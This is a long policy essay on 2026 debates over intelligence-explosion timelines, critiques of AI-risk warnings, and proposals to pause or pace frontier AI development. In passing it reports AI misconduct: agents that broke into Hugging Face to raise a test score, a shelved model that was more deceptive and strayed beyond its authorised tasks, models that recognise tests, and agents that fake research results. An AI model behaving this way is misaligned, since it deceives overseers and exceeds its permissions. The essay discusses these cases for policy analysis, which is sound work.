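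Patel's timeline shortened considerably during 2026. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) estimates that AI will be as good as the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, and possibly in only a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could plausibly happen as early as 2027.

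Patel's argument starts from mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because a computer can check whether an answer is right. He thinks AI research also has plenty of measures that a computer can check. In later replies to objections, he granted that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics, but it can't edit his videos. He expects AI that is narrowly good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and broad ability to follow from that. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so this would be about six times the average pace since then. Christiano's scenario requires a factor of 18, which makes Patel's a good deal easier to believe.

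Cindy Wu objected on X that before AI can improve a measure, someone has to define one that it can't cheat on, and that this is most of the work. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar game. He added that good methods tend to spread beyond their original purpose, as the Transformer spread beyond translation. This is a decent answer for general ability, but it works less well for qualities such as honesty or good judgement, which prediction scores don't capture.

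Patel's shift is also not fully independent of Kokotajlo's team, since he thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the essay.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | During 2027 | Slightly over 50% |
| Kokotajlo | An explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
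| Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | By 2040 | 50% |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | During 2027 | A little under 50% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Expected, no figure |

Nobody in the table thinks an explosion is far-fetched. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about the direction of AI progress from claims about its speed and the size of its effects. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about speed. Other researchers doubt that the work AI now does inside the companies is leading towards an explosion at all.

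### Does delegated work add up to an explosion?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, responded in late September to Anthropic's graph of how much research Claude does. He thinks people who see an explosion coming in that graph conflate several different things. People can hand a task to AI without fully automating it, and can automate many tasks without automating the whole process. Automating the process may not speed up progress, faster progress may not lead to still faster progress, and even if it does, the result may not be an explosion.

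Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected that once AI could write nearly all the code, output would explode and engineers would lose their jobs. Many companies have since reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it remains unclear how much users have gained. He expects the same in AI research, where people will hand over whatever they can specify as a task and keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to define, so they will remain the bottleneck. He is glad of that because it also keeps them in control.

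He adds that science as a whole has slowed by most measures even as individual scientists have become more productive. AI could make this worse, since researchers who consult similar models may end up with similar ideas.

Narayanan was writing about five weeks before METR published its report. If METR is right, delegation at Anthropic did come with faster progress, so one of the gaps he pointed to has closed at one company. He could answer that METR found a doubling in the rate at which benchmark scores rise, whereas he argues that people can recognise true scientific progress only in retrospect. But if no measurement taken at the time can count as evidence of progress, nothing Anthropic or METR could publish in 2027 would show that he was wrong.

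Narayanan sets out his wider position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay written with Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed the world a great deal, rather than a separate species with plans of its own. An SAR in 2027 would not refute this, because its effects outside the laboratory could still take decades.

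Naam offers numbers instead of precedents. He is hard to dismiss as someone who doesn't understand exponential growth, since he foresaw the rapid fall in the cost of solar power, according to the introduction to Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. In his November essay, he estimated from benchmark trends that the best models of 1 September should complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company, which works out to about twelve minutes, and 177 times Google's, which works out to about nine.

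An agent that reliably finishes only twelve-minute tasks isn't close to running a research programme. It can still speed one up if people check its work and let it try several times, so Naam's figures don't contradict METR's doubling. But they make it harder to believe that an SAR is months away, especially as OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. Naam considers several objections himself, including that some of the tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two, which could be tested with data Anthropic holds.

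Epoch AI, which runs the public version of the capabilities index, found that the best score in the world had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. This fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic caught up with a speed-up OpenAI had already had, because a second speed-up across the industry would have bent the line upward. But on 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra. Extending the 14-point line from the early reasoning models gives roughly 167 to 169 for that date, so Fable 5.2 was four to six months ahead of it. One model can't establish a new slope, but if the next few are also above the line, the catching-up explanation will look much weaker.

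### How future AIs would treat people

A person could accept Kokotajlo's dates and still think his warning misplaced if they expected the resulting AIs to treat people well. Patel describes this question of how AIs would treat people as another important disagreement between the two men. They discussed whether superintelligence would be more like humanity's descendants or like invaders, and how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice.

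Patel had introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI will probably kill everyone within the next few years, and Erdil as believing that it won't. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that unless the companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control and misaligned AIs will be running things within a couple of years. He thinks what happens to people after that depends on those AIs' goals.

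The niceness of today's models is evidence that niceness might come easily to later systems too, since developers will build those systems from similar methods and similar human writing, and will probably use today's models to help train them. But people have seen this niceness only while they could still switch the models off, and models that had taken control might or might not stay nice. Christiano's point that models can recognise tests weakens this evidence further.

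The kind of training also matters, because companies increasingly train models to complete long tasks for a score. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a better test result, and nothing in the incident suggests malice. So a model can be pleasant in conversation but reckless when carrying out tasks, which is almost all that models would do in an intelligence explosion.

Descendants and invaders are both imperfect comparisons for AIs. Children inherit their parents' world gradually, and their parents can watch how they handle a little power before they get more. The argument over dates is partly about safety, because people will have many years to watch AIs in the same way if full automation comes in 2040, but almost no time if the explosion takes a few months, however nice the first systems are.

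Erdil and Kokotajlo also discussed whether misalignment would slow recursive self-improvement. It plausibly could, because a company can't leave research to agents that fake their results. Bad results would make the next model worse, and somebody would have to find out why. This would help with crude cheating, which ruins the research, but would do little about an AI that does excellent research while wanting something its developers don't.

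### Whom the warnings serve

Other critics object to the warnings without predicting a later date. Natasha Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) appeared in The Intercept on 14 September, just after Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk backed calls to slow AI development. She thinks speculating about whether they mean it is a waste of time. Whatever they believe, she argues, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid the known harms of AI, including data centres and AI weapons.

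She is suspicious because the people who profit from AI are likely to profit from investment in AI safety as well, and because the executives spoke up just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She also dislikes the story that AI is approaching a threshold that leads to either destruction or salvation, since it leaves out harms such as polluted water and badly taught classes.

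In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the magazine Prospect in October, Philip Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation could cause such a panic when people had been making the same claims for years. He blames journalists and politicians for assuming that those who build a technology must know best. In his view, the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. The claim that AI could kill everyone flatters these men, he argues, because it implies that only a genius could build something so dangerous. He says the real counter-argument is about this framing, not about probabilities.

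Ball is right that building a system doesn't make someone an expert on what it will do to the world. Even the best-known estimate of the risk of extinction is less certain than it sounded. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) quotes both parts of the remark. Ball quotes only the first, although the second would have helped his case.

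### Interest, sincerity and truth

Many of those giving the warnings have risked or given up money or jobs to do so, which is an obvious reply to the charge that they are trying to raise a company's share price. Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI equity, Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely.

But the reply doesn't answer either critic. Lennard sets aside the question of sincerity, and Ball thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth. People often give up money for false beliefs. Coxon's lost shares show that he meant what he said, but they aren't evidence about whether r is above 1.

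A speaker's stake in a claim is also a good reason to check it, but not to call it false. Erdil works for Google DeepMind, whose business would suffer if governments decided that an explosion was imminent, but that is no reason to dismiss his 20% estimate. The same applies to Altman. Samrat X and Sharma made this point in the Indian outlet Newslaundry when they proposed a camp for people who think both that the AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone.

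The evidence that the warnings make money is also mixed. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares had fallen during that week's alarm, but Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion two months later, so the alarm evidently hadn't ruined its prospects. There is a simpler explanation than hers for why the executives spoke that week, and it doesn't involve data centres. Coxon's posts had gone viral a few days earlier, and reporters wanted to know what his former bosses thought. Lennard could answer that the executives still chose to talk about a danger from future products rather than the harms of the ones they already sell.

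The claim about distraction is the most important, because it could be true even if every warning were sincere and correct. Legislators have limited time, and time spent on superintelligence leaves less for wastewater. But Lennard's own examples count against her. The heads of the AI companies signed a public statement about extinction in 2023, and in the three years since, opposition to data centres has grown into a mass movement. The talk of extinction didn't prevent that growth, though it might have slowed it.

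Some remedies also serve both causes. Fewer data centres would mean less pollution and less computing power for an intelligence explosion. Compulsory incident reporting would help both people AI is harming now and people worried about 2027. The two causes diverge when a government accepts a voluntary promise about future models and considers its work on AI done, which is the outcome Lennard has most reason to fear.

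Ball is wrong to set the numbers aside. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, that is true regardless of who says so and why. Those who doubt the dates don't support him either. Erdil thinks 2027 is probably too early, but his 20% estimate is still far too high for a danger that the industry made up.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) questions what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. At Anthropic in August, people still led about three-quarters of the research, and executives decided how many chips to buy and which models to train. Salvaggio argues that calling this a machine improving itself makes business decisions sound inevitable, and Ball makes the same complaint. Kokotajlo would presumably agree that those decisions could go differently, since his forecast assumes that nobody makes the companies slow down.

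Salvaggio also points out that Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence behind METR's estimate shortly before selling shares to the public. He describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic and METR as having close ties to the industry. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, so "commissioned" is a little strong, but his point about the evidence stands. Naam, who argues about data rather than motives, calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects to double its pace of progress. Ball complained in October that the public was taking the industry's word for how dangerous its products are. A month later, people had to trust METR in much the same way, because they couldn't see the evidence it vouched for behind the most important measurement in the debate.

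## The slowdown the forecasters ask for and the response so far

The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, but the forecasters hope somebody will. In their post of 10 November, Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier development or at least limit its pace. They would prefer an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

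Christiano wants companies to pause one kind of research until they get better at keeping secrets. Dario Amodei wants Anthropic and the rest of the industry to slow down without stopping. Their proposals would have very different effects on when an SAR arrives, though headlines tend to describe them all as calls for a slowdown.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project had already designed its international agreement by July. Its *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a detailed scenario like *AI 2027*, but it describes what the group thinks should happen. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen wants the development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

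Kokotajlo compared Plan A with four alternatives in an August interview with Lawfare, a site about law and national security. Plan D is to race at full speed. Plan C is to slow down by a few months at most, so that American companies stay ahead of Chinese ones. He estimated the American lead at about six months. Plan B adds efforts to slow China down against its will, from export controls to sabotage and military strikes. Plan S is to shut down development altogether.

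Neither government would take the other's word, so Plan A relies on what Kokotajlo calls total research transparency. The countries involved would control the supply of AI chips and send all new ones to data centres open to inspection. Data centres that serve customers would keep conversations as private as they are now, but slow connections between their chips would make training a new model there very inefficient. Research and training would happen in separate data centres, where inspectors from the United States, China and other countries would check that operators log and publish everything.

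Publication would let outside scientists debate which step in training caused a model to misbehave. It would also make it harder for a company to give a chatbot with 100 million users a hidden political agenda. Companies would also learn their rivals' methods, which Kokotajlo wants because he considers concentration of power the second-greatest danger, after loss of control. He thinks that even several competing companies could become a monopoly if they are all in one country, since its government could nationalise them.

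The new data centres would make a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast. If getting from automated research to superintelligence would take a year with today's chips, it would take about five weeks with a hundred times as many. Plan A therefore gives both governments switches to destroy the new data centres if the deal collapses. Using the switches is less likely to start a war than firing missiles at the data centres. For people who distrust the switches, Kokotajlo suggests that the United States build its data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

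If the same guess is right, the inspections would have to be very good, because a secret project with a tenth of the open projects' computing power would still do research at about a third of their speed. It could also read everything they published.

Plan A lets AI keep improving. In the scenario, AI is as good as top professionals in nearly every field by 2035, and governments limit economic growth to one doubling a year. Kokotajlo said he may regret that little of importance happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation should come first, because China is more likely to join something the United States has already begun.

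In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published on 1 December, Lifland (2026) calls for AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. He wants negotiations to follow. If China is determined to race whatever happens, he thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing, while trying to slow China down.

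### Why theft would make it harder to stop

Christiano's pause would cover algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get a stronger model out of the same chips. It would last until companies can protect their research secrets and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model. A rival that learns the research secrets can train a similar model of its own.

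According to Patel, Christiano argues that China could otherwise steal the superintelligence during the intelligence explosion, and that the companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

A company can pause without falling behind only if it has a lead. If it is six months ahead and finds that its newest model is deceiving its staff, it can spend four months fixing the problem and still be ahead when it resumes. The table shows how theft changes this if a rival that steals the recipe needs three months to train its own version. All the figures except the six-month lead are invented.

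| What the rival steals | Leader's remaining lead | Leader's position after a four-month stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Six months | Two months ahead |
| The training recipe | Three months | One month behind |
| The weights | None | Four months behind |

A thief who steals a model's weights also gets the model's flaws. The company that built the model has seen it misbehave, but the thief may not have seen the evidence or may not believe it. The company then has to choose between continuing with a model it distrusts and watching somebody else continue with the same one. Christiano told Patel there was a good chance that a powerful system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen while a company was holding it back for safety.

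So it makes sense to improve security before the explosion, since better security takes time to build and each month of delay during an explosion means losing far more progress. Lifland and colleagues share this worry, and expect that if companies train an SAR in the near future, China could probably steal the recipe and maybe even the weights.

The argument is weaker if the thief is short of chips. Kokotajlo guesses that a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would do research at about a third of the leader's speed, even with the same model. The leader could therefore pause briefly and then pull ahead again, though a long pause would still be risky.

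Plan A would publish the recipe that Christiano wants to protect. The two ideas are compatible if secrecy comes first, because it matters most while countries are racing and less once inspectors can see what everyone is training. But nobody can take back a published recipe. If the agreement later failed, every country would start the next race with the best methods available, and destroying the new data centres would not change that.

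### Amodei's slower pace

On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow down. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also worried by the Hugging Face incident, and feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

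Amodei wrote that pacing means companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so, without halting training or technical progress. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for people to learn much from them about the risks of later ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

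Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as supervisors do at some banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Vonk (2026) writes in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, a post on a small Dutch technology blog, that such an agreement could range from a ban on using AI for bioweapons to a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and that Amodei considers the strongest version unlikely.

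Vonk adds that Anthropic may redact security or commercial secrets from the evaluators' findings, but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. He objects that Anthropic also chooses the evaluators and writes their contract. METR's November assessment was heavily redacted, which shows how much can be withheld under this kind of rule.

The three proposals compare as follows.

| | AI Futures Project | Christiano | Amodei, September |
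|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The whole industry, then the American and Chinese governments | The leading AI companies | Anthropic, then companies in democracies, then governments |
| What stops | AI research and development, which later resumes under inspection | Algorithmic progress | Nothing, but capabilities improve more slowly |
| For how long | Until there is a deal, which then delays superintelligence for many years | Until weights and secrets are secure | No fixed period, though he hopes to gain a year or two |
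| Who checks | Inspectors from several countries, and anyone who reads the published logs | Patel's summary names nobody | Evaluators inside each company |

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block a model's release, or even the company's internal use of it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

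The waiting period would slow the feedback loop directly, because a company would always be doing its research with AI that was two or three months old. Lifland estimates that the wait, if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, would delay an SAR by about two months and TED-AI, the next milestone, by about 3.5 to 5 months. The delay presumably grows because each delayed model delays the next one further. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait.

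Lifland disagrees more with Amodei's proposal to block models that reach certain capabilities unless safety has improved to match. Somebody would have to judge whether a model is safe enough, and he thinks disputes over such judgements are unavoidable given the state of the science. He would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research, which is presumably easier to check. The limit would have to be severe to slow research much. If Kokotajlo's guess about computing power is right, halving the amount available would leave research at about 70% of its former speed.

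### The case against pausing now

Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

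If the American lead over China is only about six months, American companies would lose it by pausing alone for longer than that. With a lead that short, Lifland thinks only an agreement with China can provide enough time, because he expects that learning how to make superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland takes him to mean that a domestic slowdown might be enough. Whether it would be depends on how long the safety research takes, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

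Amodei's November essay allows for some restraint despite competition with China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's view that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The researcher Richard Ngo goes further, criticising *AI 2040* itself for reinforcing the idea of a race. He thinks nobody wins if whoever finishes first loses control of its AI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo might be right, but that the group had wanted to start from what policymakers in Washington already believed.

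Factories would keep making chips during a pause on research. If research stopped for a year and computing power tripled in that time, in line with Kwa's growth estimate, research would resume at about 1.7 times its previous speed, by Kokotajlo's guess. Some of the time gained by pausing would then be lost. How much is lost depends on what people do with the year, and the pause might be worth the faster restart if it produced good security and better ways to test models.

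Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel put this line at the top of the published conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." The worry makes sense, because a pause lasts only as long as voters and politicians support it. If they agree to one before they see why it is needed, they may abandon it as soon as it becomes expensive, and they would then be harder to persuade again.

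If Kokotajlo's dates are right, it might be too late to pause by the time most people understand the danger. Waiting a year for the public to understand would be risky even on Erdil's own figures, which imply about a one-in-ten chance that the explosion comes during that year.

The two men do agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. This is hard to combine with Amodei's approach of seeking cooperation on safety while maintaining export controls on chips. The controls limit what China could do with a stolen model, but they also make China less willing to cooperate.

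American competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. An article in Lawfare quotes a market-leading AI company as saying it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The article argues that legal uncertainty already discourages companies from cooperating on safety, and that a coordinated pause is the hardest case. Amodei's second step has the same problem, and he wrote that some of the most useful coordination would need government support.

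### What the companies have done

Before September, industry leaders mostly asked for the ability to slow down later. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the July employees' statement asking for this, according to Fortune (2026). When Amodei called for an actual slowdown, Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. Altman also promised that OpenAI would accept similar outside oversight, as AFP reported in Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.

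On 28 September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI (2026) has since written in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

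This is good evidence that a failed safety test can stop a release at OpenAI. But the interruption lasted only about seven weeks, until the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Shelving a product is also different from pausing research. An intelligence explosion would depend on the models a company uses internally, so it could go ahead without any new releases.

Anthropic's main response came on 30 November, after METR's report and the forecasts based on it. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones, and that the wait could grow. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wants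 the time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. More than 100 technical staff are moving from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment.

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues in the meantime, and a training run that starts in January can use improvements found in December. His figure excludes the effect of moving 100 people to other work, which may slow Anthropic more than the postponement itself. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect, delaying an SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about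 four if Anthropic kept it up throughout an explosion.

Anthropic is improving the protection of its weights, which is part of what Christiano asked for, but its algorithmic research continues. None of these steps amounts to the "substantial deliberate slowdown" that the November forecasts exclude. If no SAR appears in 2027, a two-week wait will do little to explain why the forecasts were wrong.

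On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web (2026) in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The Center for AI Safety (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November in its newsletter *AISN #86*.

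The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings but disagree about whether it should change its conduct or drop the warnings, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of support for a pause.

Amodei defends Anthropic's position near the front of the race as a way to set standards that other companies copy. When recruits join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that the standards Anthropic is setting are still "woefully inadequate", and that a company could set a good example from second place.

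### Trump and Congress

President Trump's position changed several times during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, 2026). On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they do not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

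The last two statements are compatible if "guardrails" means mostly voluntary measures, which the government has relied on so far. It set up a voluntary security review of advanced models in August, before any of these remarks. Amodei writes that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and that the administration has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A law that let officials block a company's internal use of its own model would go much further, and Trump's most recent statement suggests he would oppose it.

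Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. To restrain China, Amodei also backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. These bills might make it easier for American companies to slow down without losing their lead, but they wouldn't require a slowdown.

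Even before Trump's speech of 19 November, Kokotajlo's group did not expect governments to adopt Plan A. After the Hugging Face incident, it raised its estimate of the chance that they would from 15% to 18%, and cut its estimate for Plan D, racing at full speed, from 30% to 20%. The remaining 62% covers all other outcomes, including a slowdown of a few months. Events since then look most like Plan C, with companies taking some extra time and nobody willing to risk the American lead.

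Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena the unredacted METR report. Members could read the analysis of bottlenecks and the forecasts in private without passing them on to rival companies, which would address Anthropic's reason for secrecy. They could then judge whether two weeks is close to enough. The subpoena would not by itself slow AI development. It would need a willing committee but no new law, and people have equal reason to support it whether or not they think Kokotajlo is right about 2027.
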